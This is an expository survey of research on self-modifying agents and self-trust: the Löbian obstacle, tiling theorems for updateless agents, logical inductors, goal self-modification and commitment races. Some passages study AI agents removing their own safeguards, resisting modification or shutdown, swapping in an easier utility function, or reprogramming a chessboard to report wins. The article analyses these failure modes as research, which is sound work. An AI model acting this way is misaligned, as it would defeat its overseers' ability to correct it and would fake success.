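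The agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, for example from the fact that the successor acts only on proofs, because it can't predict and check everything the successor will do. If it could predict a more intelligent successor in that much detail, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

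1. The successor will perform some act b, and only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. The first agent knows this rule, so it can prove that T proves "if b, then G", whichever act b turns out to be.
3. To conclude that the successor will achieve G, it also needs the statement "if T proves 'if b, then G', then b does lead to G".
4. It doesn't know which act the successor will choose, so it needs this statement for every possible b.
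5. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement for a particular b only if T already proves that b leads to G.

The first agent can therefore trust its successor in general only if T proves that every available act, however destructive, leads to G. T would then be useless for choosing between acts. If the agent wanted to trust the successor's proofs on every subject, T would also have to prove contradictions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

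The obstacle arises even when the successor reasons exactly as well as the agent that wants to build it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system that the machine uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs, the machine can't act on the report alone. It has to check every line of the proof, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

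The obstacle also affects agents that don't modify themselves. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is part of the world has to treat its future self as another part of its environment. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe default act, such as doing nothing. It accepts a suggestion from an untrusted program only with a proof that the suggested act is at least as good as the default. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will use the same rule and proof system for its next decision. By the same reasoning, it can't prove that this future self will do at least as well as the default.

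They point out a second difficulty for the Gödel machine, whose default is to carry on as it is. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine has to prove that carrying on would be worse. But if its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove any statement, true or false, and carrying on might lead it by chance to adopt the best possible program. The machine cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this out and cannot prove that the rewrite is better.

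This second argument does not cover every case. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that could get the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but whose current program begins with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. Starting to press immediately is better than anything the current program could switch to later, even by luck. The new program doesn't need to prove anything either, so the machine doesn't have to trust the new program's reasoning. The Löbian obstacle arises when the successor will continue to make its own decisions by proof.

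### Trusting only weaker systems

Löb's theorem still allows a system to prove that a weaker system is reliable. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later system add to the previous one the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ left and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Yudkowsky compared the strength of such an agent's proof system to a telomere, the stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

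The agent's everyday reasoning would hardly suffer, because ZFC is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics, but the agent could no longer approve rewrites. Its designers could start it at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, or give it a system stronger than every system on the infinite list. In the second case, the agent could choose how many rewrites its descendants could make, but the number would still have to be finite.

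The LessWrong essay describes long telomeres as a feasible approach except for a philosophical objection. People seem able to reason about changing themselves without using up a fixed supply of trust, and it is unclear how an agent with a telomere could ever justify becoming one that reasons as people do.

### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions in which the chain of successors never ends and no agent's strength falls below a chosen level. One uses an infinite series of systems, each of which trusts the next. The other, called parametric polymorphism, uses a number κ whose value the system never specifies. Roughly, the agent trusts reasoning up to κ levels deep and its successor has one level fewer, but since κ has no stated value, the two are in the same position. *Tiling Agents with Transfinite Parametric Polymorphism*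 explains that no agent in the chain ever learns anything about κ, so even a distant successor never discovers that κ has run out, and each agent can build another.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that somebody press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons: "Suppose I don't press the button now. At the next step I will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Whatever I prove is true, so the button gets pressed either way, and I can safely wait." It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

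The argument works for any endless chain in which each agent fully trusts the proofs of the next. Every agent in such a chain can prove that the button will get pressed, and if they all act on these proofs, nobody presses it. Unlimited trust therefore lets the agents prove something false. An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from justifying a delay. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

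In 2013 Fallenstein found a compromise: an infinite series of systems that prove only truths, in which each system proves that statements of a limited kind are true if the next system proves them. These statements claim that something holds at every step, where a computation can check any single step. "The AI never destroys the world" can be such a claim in a computable environment. "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not, because no number of steps without a press would refute it. An agent that uses these systems can trust its successors to avoid a disaster, but not to complete a task that has no deadline.

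Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that value later rewards less. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before. All steps after the tenth can then add at most 1/512 to the total. The agent can therefore express a comparison between two infinite totals as a series of finite checks, so the comparison falls in the class of statements on which the agent can trust its successor. Discounting also gives the agent a reason not to procrastinate, since pressing the button later is worth less than pressing it now.

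A related method, model polymorphism, requires a proof that an act is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, implemented part of the necessary reasoning in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. Their software can infer a statement from the fact that it is provable, but only by assuming that there is a large cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The software can repeat this step, so a user can verify that a system keeps some safety property when it replaces itself.

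Kumar and his team then tried to verify a toy self-modifying agent in a simulated environment called Botworld. Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking, according to Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019). The team built much of the software it needed and learned more about what a prototype would require.

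### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's approach lets the agent act on a sentence that is assertible, a weaker condition than being true. He adds this notion to arithmetic, where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In his system, if A holds, then A is assertible, but no general rule allows A to be inferred from "A is assertible". He also drops the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not.

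With these restrictions, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver shows that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions.

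He then adds a rule that if A would permit an act, so would "A is assertible". The machine can now act on its assistant's report, because anything the assistant has proved is assertible. The rule also helps when the machine can prove that each instance of a general claim has a proof, but cannot prove the general claim itself. This can happen in any consistent system of ordinary arithmetic. For instance, such a system can prove that, for every number n, it has a proof that n does not encode a contradiction. But it can't conclude that no number encodes a contradiction, because it would then have proved its own consistency.

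Delegating decisions is harder, because the machine has to approve every judgement its successor might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. In a self-modifying program, this could mean protecting some of the code from rewriting.

For the case where the successor must act, Weaver counts levels of assertibility. The first agent acts if it can prove that success is assertible κ₁ times over, the second needs κ₂ times, and so on, with each κ one less than the one before. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so, as in parametric polymorphism, the κs have no definite values. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one. The solution also seems to let every agent in the chain procrastinate by passing the task on, because his argument requires only that the successor perform some permitted act,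 and building another successor is permitted.

### Beliefs instead of proofs

Löb's theorem also creates problems for theories of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that a version of the theorem holds for any agent that meets four conditions. The agent must believe what follows from its beliefs, believe every theorem of its logic, believe that it has the beliefs it has, and be able to understand sentences that refer to themselves. The most widely used logic of knowledge meets these conditions if it allows such sentences, and it also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement, including false ones. The most widely used logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, but Löb's theorem implies that the agent does believe one.

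Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with weaker axioms. He is unwilling to give up the principle that knowledge is true, and the first two conditions hold in every standard logic of this type. The natural condition to weaken is therefore the third, the agent's complete insight into its own beliefs. An agent could then know something without knowing that it knows it, as people plausibly do. Weakening this condition is less useful for an agent that acts on formal proofs, because such an agent can check any proof it finds and so can always prove that it has one.

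Another option is to give up certainty. Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can prove its proofs are reliable, but not directly to one that only considers this very likely. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with making this observation in 2013, but point out that he didn't show that such agents would build successors like themselves.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others devised a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It cannot describe these probabilities perfectly, for reasons like those behind the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but its description can be accurate to within any margin, however small. Fallenstein later showed that this system is also subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form, so replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically solve the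 problem.

Small doubts also accumulate. If an agent is 99.9% sure that each rewrite is safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that a thousand rewrites are all safe is about 37%. But an agent that acts on beliefs can change its mind, unlike one that acts on proofs, which is committed to whatever it has proved. Kumar suggested that logical inductors might give an agent a satisfactory way to reason about its own reasoning.

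### Whether the obstacle concerns real systems

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives two reasons to doubt the value of safety proofs. First, AI succeeded after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Second, any proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is. Hibbard regards these assumptions as arbitrary, and therefore considers the proofs no more reliable than statistical calculations. Kumar (2017) also considered it premature to demand proofs about AI systems in general, because nobody could yet specify precisely what the systems should do.

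Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But a successor's source code is a mathematical object, and they expect self-improving systems to use some form of logic whenever they need very high confidence about it. This is more plausible now that AI agents write long formal proofs, as they did for the Lean project on program games. The argument addresses Hibbard's first point better than his second, since a proof about code doesn't show that the code will have good effects in the world.

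They also argue that the difficulty isn't confined to proofs. The procrastination paradox can affect any agent that will leave a task undone if it trusts its successor enough. This is a good reason to give such agents deadlines, but it is weaker evidence that the Löbian obstacle itself will affect learned systems, which may modify themselves without justifying the change in general terms.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) shows how a system can use proofs to control its own modification while avoiding the Löbian obstacle. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change with evidence that it is acceptable, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. One example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. Each change needs a Lean proof that it extends the language without altering what already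 works. The checker admits a rule under which the expression (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result.

Each of these proofs covers one change, so the system never has to prove that everything a successor proves will be true. Its builders decide which proofs to trust when they choose the checker. The rules for admitting changes can also change, but only with approval from the level above. Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

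A system could also replace the checker without running into the obstacle by proving that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would have accepted. This is a claim about two programs, and the system doesn't have to prove that its own axioms are sound. But the new checker then can't verify any theorem that the old one couldn't.

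## When an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself

The Löbian obstacle arises because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need such a proof. It rewrites itself only if it expects more utility from doing so than from leaving its code alone. A UDT agent should have no reason to rewrite itself, since it already does what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. Nobody had published a proof of this until Demski and colleagues sketched three theorems in March 2025.

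Demski has another reason to prefer this approach to the proof-based one. He wants researchers to prove that a whole design has some safety property and will keep it, rather than making an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues treat an agent at each moment of decision as a separate chooser. One chooser trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, which may be its own later self or a different agent. This kind of trust depends on which modifications are available. For example, an agent might trust its later self if it could change only that self's chess openings, but not if it could also change whether that self keeps promises.

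A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier selves trust its later selves, even when the agent could make changes that remove those properties. A single safety property rarely tiles. The argument that an agent will keep it relies on other facts about the agent, such as how it makes decisions, and fails if the agent would change those. So researchers usually have to study an agent's whole design.

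Theorems of this kind could have four uses. First, they could show when an AI system would trust its successors and so have no motive to remove its safeguards, either by editing its own code or by manipulating people into doing so. Second, they could test whether a decision theory is rational, because a theory that recommends switching to a different one is in a sense inconsistent. CDT fails this test, because its followers would rewrite themselves before meeting Newcomb's predictor. Third, they could show when humans can trust an AI design, meaning that people who built an AI that way would have no cause to wish they had built it differently. Fourth, they could show when an AI would trust humans and so not try to stop or manipulate them when they came to modify it or shut it down, a property that researchers call corrigibility.

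All three theorems concern a single agent whose later self has the same prior and utility function. They are therefore much more relevant to AI systems that modify themselves than to trust between humans and AI, where the two sides may want different things. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that tiling theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

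The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy in one step. Suppose a robot expects that the counterfactual mugger may ask it for $10 on Tuesday. On Monday it can solder a circuit into itself that will make it pay. It could also pretend to solder, so convincingly that no observer could tell the difference, and still pay on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues call this second policy the effective version of the first, because it produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

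The theorem assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its effective behaviour, much as Yudkowsky and Soares required of a fair problem. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves. Given this assumption, every self-modifying policy has an effective version that is just as good. UDT 1.1 considers that version too, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

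The assumption leaves out speed, one of the main reasons to rewrite a program. In this model, a self-modification only changes some of the agent's responses, so a rewrite that produced the same responses with less computation would have no value. In Schmidhuber's machine, utility also depends on computing time. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent dropping a safeguard that its utility function gives no weight, since the agent may be indifferent between keeping it and dropping it.

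Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied for a different reason. A single calculation settles every response, so the agent doesn't really make one decision that relies on another. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it acts, it does no significant reasoning about its later self. This goes against the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting everything the successor will do.

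### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 considers one response at a time and can be uncertain about the others, so it is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent that strongly expects to press red on the other try also presses red on this one. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself to follow UDT 1.1.

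The second theorem rules out these traps by assumption. It assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, judged separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own response. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but green looks worse on each press.

Now suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying act. The effective version of its policy is just as good overall, because only effective behaviour matters. By the coordination assumption, the pretended act in that version must look at least as good as the real one, which contradicts the preference. The proof is valid, but it does little to explain how an agent could come to trust itself. Demski and colleagues write that the agent relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

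### Reasoning about one's own decision rule

The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose a robot chooses what to do today and will choose again tomorrow, with these expected utilities:

| Act today | Recharge tomorrow | Explore tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 9 |
| Pretend to solder | 6 | 8 |

The robot could also really solder today, and so force itself either to recharge or to explore tomorrow. The theorem needs five assumptions.

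- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it installs is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a real modification is worth the same as the pretended one combined with the response that the real one would have forced.
- Faith in joint argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value): suppose the robot will respond tomorrow with whatever a search for the best combination of acts would select. It must expect at least the value of the best combination, without necessarily knowing what that response is.
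- Action coordination: the robot is certain that the best response for tomorrow, judged on its own, is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the robot is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 rates highest, though it need not know what that will be.

Consider soldering in a circuit that makes the robot recharge tomorrow.

1. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to solder and then recharging, which is 6.
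2. The best act to combine with recharging is cleaning, which gives 7.
3. The best combination of all is to clean and then explore, which gives 9.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the robot expects at least 9 if it cleans today and tomorrow makes whatever response the search for the best combination selects.
5. By action coordination, that is also the response UDT 1.0 selects when it considers tomorrow on its own.
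6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the robot will make that response anyway. So it expects at least 9 from cleaning today and leaving its circuits alone.

Let w(a, b) be the expected utility of doing a today and b tomorrow, and V(a) that of doing a today and leaving tomorrow open. If a ranges over acts that don't modify the robot, the chain for a rewrite that forces b is:

V(rewrite) = w(pretend, b) ≤ max_a w(a, b) ≤ max_{a, b′} w(a, b′) ≤ max_a V(a)

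Forcing itself to explore is worth 8, which is also less than 9. In this proof, unlike the earlier ones, the agent trusts its later decision because of the rule that will produce it, without needing to know what the decision will be.

### Knowing how good the next chess move will be

The argument depends most on step 4. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose a player's calculations would rate the three available moves at 0, 1 and 4 pawns. Faith in joint argmax would require the player to expect at least 4 pawns from "whatever I decide to play" before finishing those calculations. A real player who knew only that the position looked promising might expect 2.

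The theorem fails without this foresight. Suppose the robot doubts that it will recognise exploring as the better option tomorrow, and so values cleaning today and deciding tomorrow at only 7.5. Soldering in a circuit that makes it explore is worth 8, so it will rewrite itself. Doubt about one's later judgement is an ordinary reason to restrict one's later choices, but the theorem excludes such doubt by assumption, and so assumes much of the trust it was meant to explain. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, since the agent must estimate its future decision as well as if it knew the decision.

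An alternative version of the theorem doesn't require the agent to search over combinations of responses. The agent needs faith only in its choice of a single response, given what it does elsewhere. But it must also be certain that learning one of its responses would never change which response is best in another situation. The button game violates this condition too, because the best button to press is whichever one the agent presses the other time.

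The theorem's other assumptions are restrictive too. It allows one change per act and assumes that the change is certain to work, but editing a program or adjusting a network's weights usually changes many responses at once. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the limit on modifications considerably, but not to remove it. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

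The proof also places one expectation inside another, so the agent needs accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. In 2013, Christiano and others devised self-referential probabilities that could make this rigorous, but no computer could feasibly calculate them.

Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, describes a sequel, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In the sequel, the agent thinks that any act might disrupt its computation, and there is no separate class of self-modifying acts with known effects. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea came from Garrabrant, who suggested at a conference that instances of UDT could communicate. Demski started from a proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, then worked out the theorem with help from Anthropic's Claude 4.

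### Trust between a logical inductor and its later self

Logical inductors assign probabilities to claims they have not yet worked out, which makes them the natural candidates for an agent that can trust itself without unlimited computation. Sam Eisenstat had earlier proved a limited tiling result for them. In his setup, the agent chooses between two acts at each step, and a known formula assigns a utility to the infinite sequence of acts. Later acts affect this utility less and less, so any preference between them would shrink toward zero and make the result trivial. Eisenstat prevents this by rescaling the utilities at each step.

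The agent compares its own future choices with those of any efficient program that picks acts without looking at the environment or the agent's estimates. By the theorem, for any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing its own acts as by letting the program choose them, apart from a difference that shrinks to zero.

This too requires a kind of faith in argmax. The agent must learn that "whatever I do next" is worth the same as the specific act it will take, even after someone tampers with a few of its past acts. Some environments make this false. For example, an environment could simulate the agent and give a reward of 0 for the act the agent is about to take and 1 for the other. The agent comes to value each specific act at one half but "whatever I do" at zero.

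The result also holds only for a fixed number of steps. An agent may be sure that a plan would succeed if carried through, yet never start because it might give up at any step. To rely on itself as the number of steps grows, the agent needs more and more confidence in each one, and the theorem doesn't provide it.

Two further restrictions make the problem easier than it should be. The agent can work out in advance what the rival program will do, so it never has to trust a program it cannot predict. Utility also depends only on the sequence of acts, so nothing in the environment can respond to how the agent decides. The agent learns to take the ten-dollar bill and to cross the Troll Bridge, but it also learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends.

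### Turning further thought into an observation

If a UDT agent's observation is its complete list of beliefs, the agent needs probabilities for sentences that are too long for an ordinary logical inductor to have assigned probabilities to yet. Eisenstat's modified inductor, called Bayesian logical induction, provides them.

The construction starts from an ordinary logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability. It leaves the prices of short sentences unchanged, apart from some rounding, and adds rules for long ones. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be L, its probability for any sentence must be the price L gives that sentence. If it supposes two lists for different days, it must use the prices from the later one. Today's price for every sentence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by each list's probability.

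Suppose today's price for "this distant digit of π is a 7" is 0.10, and tomorrow's list will price the statement at either 0.30 or 0.05. If x is the probability of the first list, then 0.30x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.10, so x must be 0.2. If the first list appears, the agent moves to 0.30 by ordinary conditioning. UDT can therefore treat the result of a day's thinking as an observation and assign an act to it.

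However, the rules are too weak, because they allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Whenever such an agent changes its mind, it had given that change zero probability. UDT also needs sensible probabilities for long sentences about its own responses to these lists. Demski and colleagues propose that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. Martín Soto suggested that belief in a general claim should carry over to each of its instances. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

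### Replacing faith with a record of success

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a manuscript that was online by June 2026, tries to replace faith in joint argmax with learning. It names no author, date or journal, so readers can judge it only by its arguments. It first allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The other steps in the chain stay the same, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The doubting robot expects 7.5 where faith would require 9, so ε is 1.5. The robot prefers soldering by 0.5, which is within that bound.

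The agent then faces the same decision repeatedly. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, a design that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. The agent chooses which of several competing hypotheses to follow. Each hypothesis recommends acts and predicts their rewards, and the agent tests these predictions against the rewards it receives. A hypothesis that recommends the best combination of acts yields the rewards it predicts, so the agent cannot keep ignoring it. The agent's average shortfall per round from the best combination tends to zero.

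Showing that an agent's average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero is a weak guarantee, because the agent might rewrite itself the first time it wants to, and that change may be permanent. If the agent wanted to rewrite itself only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average would still tend to zero, since those rounds would become a vanishing share of the total.

The manuscript makes progress on the problem of beliefs about beliefs. The agent acts directly on its estimates of value, and the argument uses only estimates the agent already has, so it doesn't need beliefs about how reliable they are. The estimates need to be accurate only on matters that affect the decision, such as the reward for each combination and how the acts rank.

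Every version of the result requires fine-grained fairness, a limit of one changed response per self-modification, and one of three further conditions.

One is branch independence, meaning that the agent's act in one situation is no evidence about its response in the other, together with an act that is best whatever the other response is. To show why independence matters, the manuscript gives an example with these values:

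| | Other response is X | Other response is Y |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Act B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B by 0.1 in both columns. But if the agent always responds with Y when it does A and with X when it does B, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. This is Newcomb's problem with the agent's own other choice in place of the prediction. Branch independence therefore excludes the kind of case UDT was designed to handle.

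A weaker condition allows such links between choices, but requires that the act the agent actually takes be the best one whatever the other response is. The agent can check this from its own estimates. But it then has a reason not to rewrite itself only in situations that meet the condition, and the best outcome may lie outside those situations. Both approaches also assume that the act with the highest true value is not a self-modification. This assumption is so close to the conclusion that neither approach explains much about why an agent would trust itself.

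The remaining route avoids that assumption by committing the agent to try every combination of acts infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The average reward for each combination must also stay constant over time. The agent doesn't have to try any irreversible modification, since by fairness it can learn the same thing by pretending to have made it. This is the most informative of the three results, but it brings back the dangers of forced experiments. A predictor that responds to how often the agent does something could also make the average rewards change over time.

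The manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor has its own logical inductor. The predecessor and successor would then have separate sets of estimates, but the argument relies on a single set.

### From one agent to two

Demski has since turned to that kind of case. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he has given lower priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. In his new model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents progress in AI, and both update on what they learn. He wants to work out when one should trust the other, which brings the research closer to the question of when people can rely on an AI.

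Demski is working on this with Anson Berns, and both use AI heavily. In *What Comes With Cheap Math*, Demski says he has Claude verify all the results in Lean, while he studies the ordinary mathematical proofs and asks Claude whether the Lean versions match them. At the time of writing, he had not read the Lean proofs or the formal statements of the theorems, so he was relying on Claude to confirm that these statements expressed the theorems he meant to prove.

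## Agents that change their own goals or decision rule

The tiling theorems for UDT concern a later self with the same prior and utility function. A program that can edit its own code could change both. It might adopt a goal that is easier to achieve, replace its decision theory, or commit itself to a threat before a negotiation starts. It might also resist a change its designers want to make.

### Offered an easier goal

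In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a general-purpose agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

In their model, each act has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. The value of an act a after a history h is

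Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′)]

Here h′ is the history one step later, V(h′) is the value of everything after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three versions of this formula. A "hedonistic" agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function, but assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but foresees that its modified self will choose differently.

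Suppose γ is 0.9, honest play earns 0.6 per step on average, and an agent that has stopped caring about chess earns 0.1. A constant reward of r per step has a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), or 10r.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

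The paper proves a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the easiest possible goal is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in how they modify it, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function. Installing a policy that did worse in even one situation that could arise would have lower value, so the agent would not do it.

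Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". Their warning about the other two types is more useful, because designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of them.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they optimise perfectly and know what each modification will do. It also assumes that neither the utility function nor the environment responds to the modifications themselves, much like the fairness assumption in the tiling theorems. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess player would leave its utility function alone but might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins.

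### Small errors and distant steps

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent may choose an act that is worth up to ε less than the best one. After t steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss, valued from that step onward, can reach

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

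The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε now may install a successor that will lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹ later. The second term is the most utility that any agent could lose. With ε at 0.01, the agent could lose that much by step 67 if γ is 0.9, or by step 918 if γ is 0.99. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best act in every situation never loses more than ε.

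Errors of knowledge, by contrast, don't grow over time. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it sees no benefit in a worse successor, and it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) however long it runs. In the first example, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The same is true of slightly wrong beliefs and of a slightly wrong discount factor, which also cause errors that don't grow.

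These are worst cases, and the exponential growth is less alarming than it sounds because the agent never loses more than ε by its own discounted standard. The result still matters if the designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is likely. Their model also includes no human who could step in and correct the agent.

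### A CDT agent with a date in its code

An agent may want to change its decision rule even if it keeps its goal. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on 1 March and will face two Newcomb problems, with the usual sums, on 3 March. One predictor copied the agent's code on 28 February and has already prepared the boxes. The other will copy the code on 2 March. Both predictors are right 99% of the time.

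The rewrite determines what the second predictor will read. If the new code takes one box, the agent can expect $990,000 from him instead of $11,000, so CDT recommends the change. But nothing the agent does on 1 March can affect the first predictor's boxes, and taking only one of them would cost $1,000 whatever they contain. The best program by CDT's standard therefore takes one box if the predictor copied the code after the rewrite, and both boxes if he copied it before.

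| Agent | Code copied on 28 February | Code copied on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, rewritten on 1 March | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The first predictor can run the old code forward and foresee the rewrite, including its exception for him, so he usually leaves his opaque box empty. An FDT agent takes one box from both predictors and has no reason to rewrite itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of a CDT agent's rewrite as having "magical significance" for the new program, and that moment also matters for copies. Two copies made after the rewrite can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but two made before it will each write a successor that defects against the other, since neither rewrite causes the other.

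Soares and Fallenstein show how somebody could exploit this. A researcher who has an agent's original source code can plant a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will plant it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides. A CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself can't change his prediction, which depends on the original code, so it remains an agent that would pay. The researcher foresees this and plants the virus.

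Yudkowsky and Soares object that agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) would rewrite themselves to stop using it. Causal decision theorists reply that a rational agent would turn itself into almost anything for a large enough reward, so its willingness to give up CDT for a million dollars doesn't show that CDT is wrong. Whichever side is right, the cut-off at the date of the rewrite matters in practice, because developers usually copy and test a system before it has any chance to rewrite itself. The people who can predict the system best will therefore be using information from before the rewrite, and the rewritten agent would still respond to their predictions as CDT recommends.

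### Committing before looking

An agent that rewrites itself to take one box is making a commitment, and commitments are also effective against rivals. Clifton uses the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight with probability 0.1. Each driver's expected payoff is then −0.1, and they crash in one game out of a hundred on average. But a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel gets a payoff of 1, because the other then does best by swerving. A program could do the same by deleting the code that lets it swerve.

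This works only for the agent that does it first. Daniel Kokotajlo called the result a commitment race. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability r that its rival has already committed, and is sure that the rival will commit if the agent waits. Waiting is then worth −1, while committing immediately is worth 1 if the rival has not committed and −10 if it has, or 1 − 11r on average. Committing is better if r is below 2/11, about 18%. Looking first would be safer, but the rival might commit in the meantime. If both agents reason like this, they both commit and crash.

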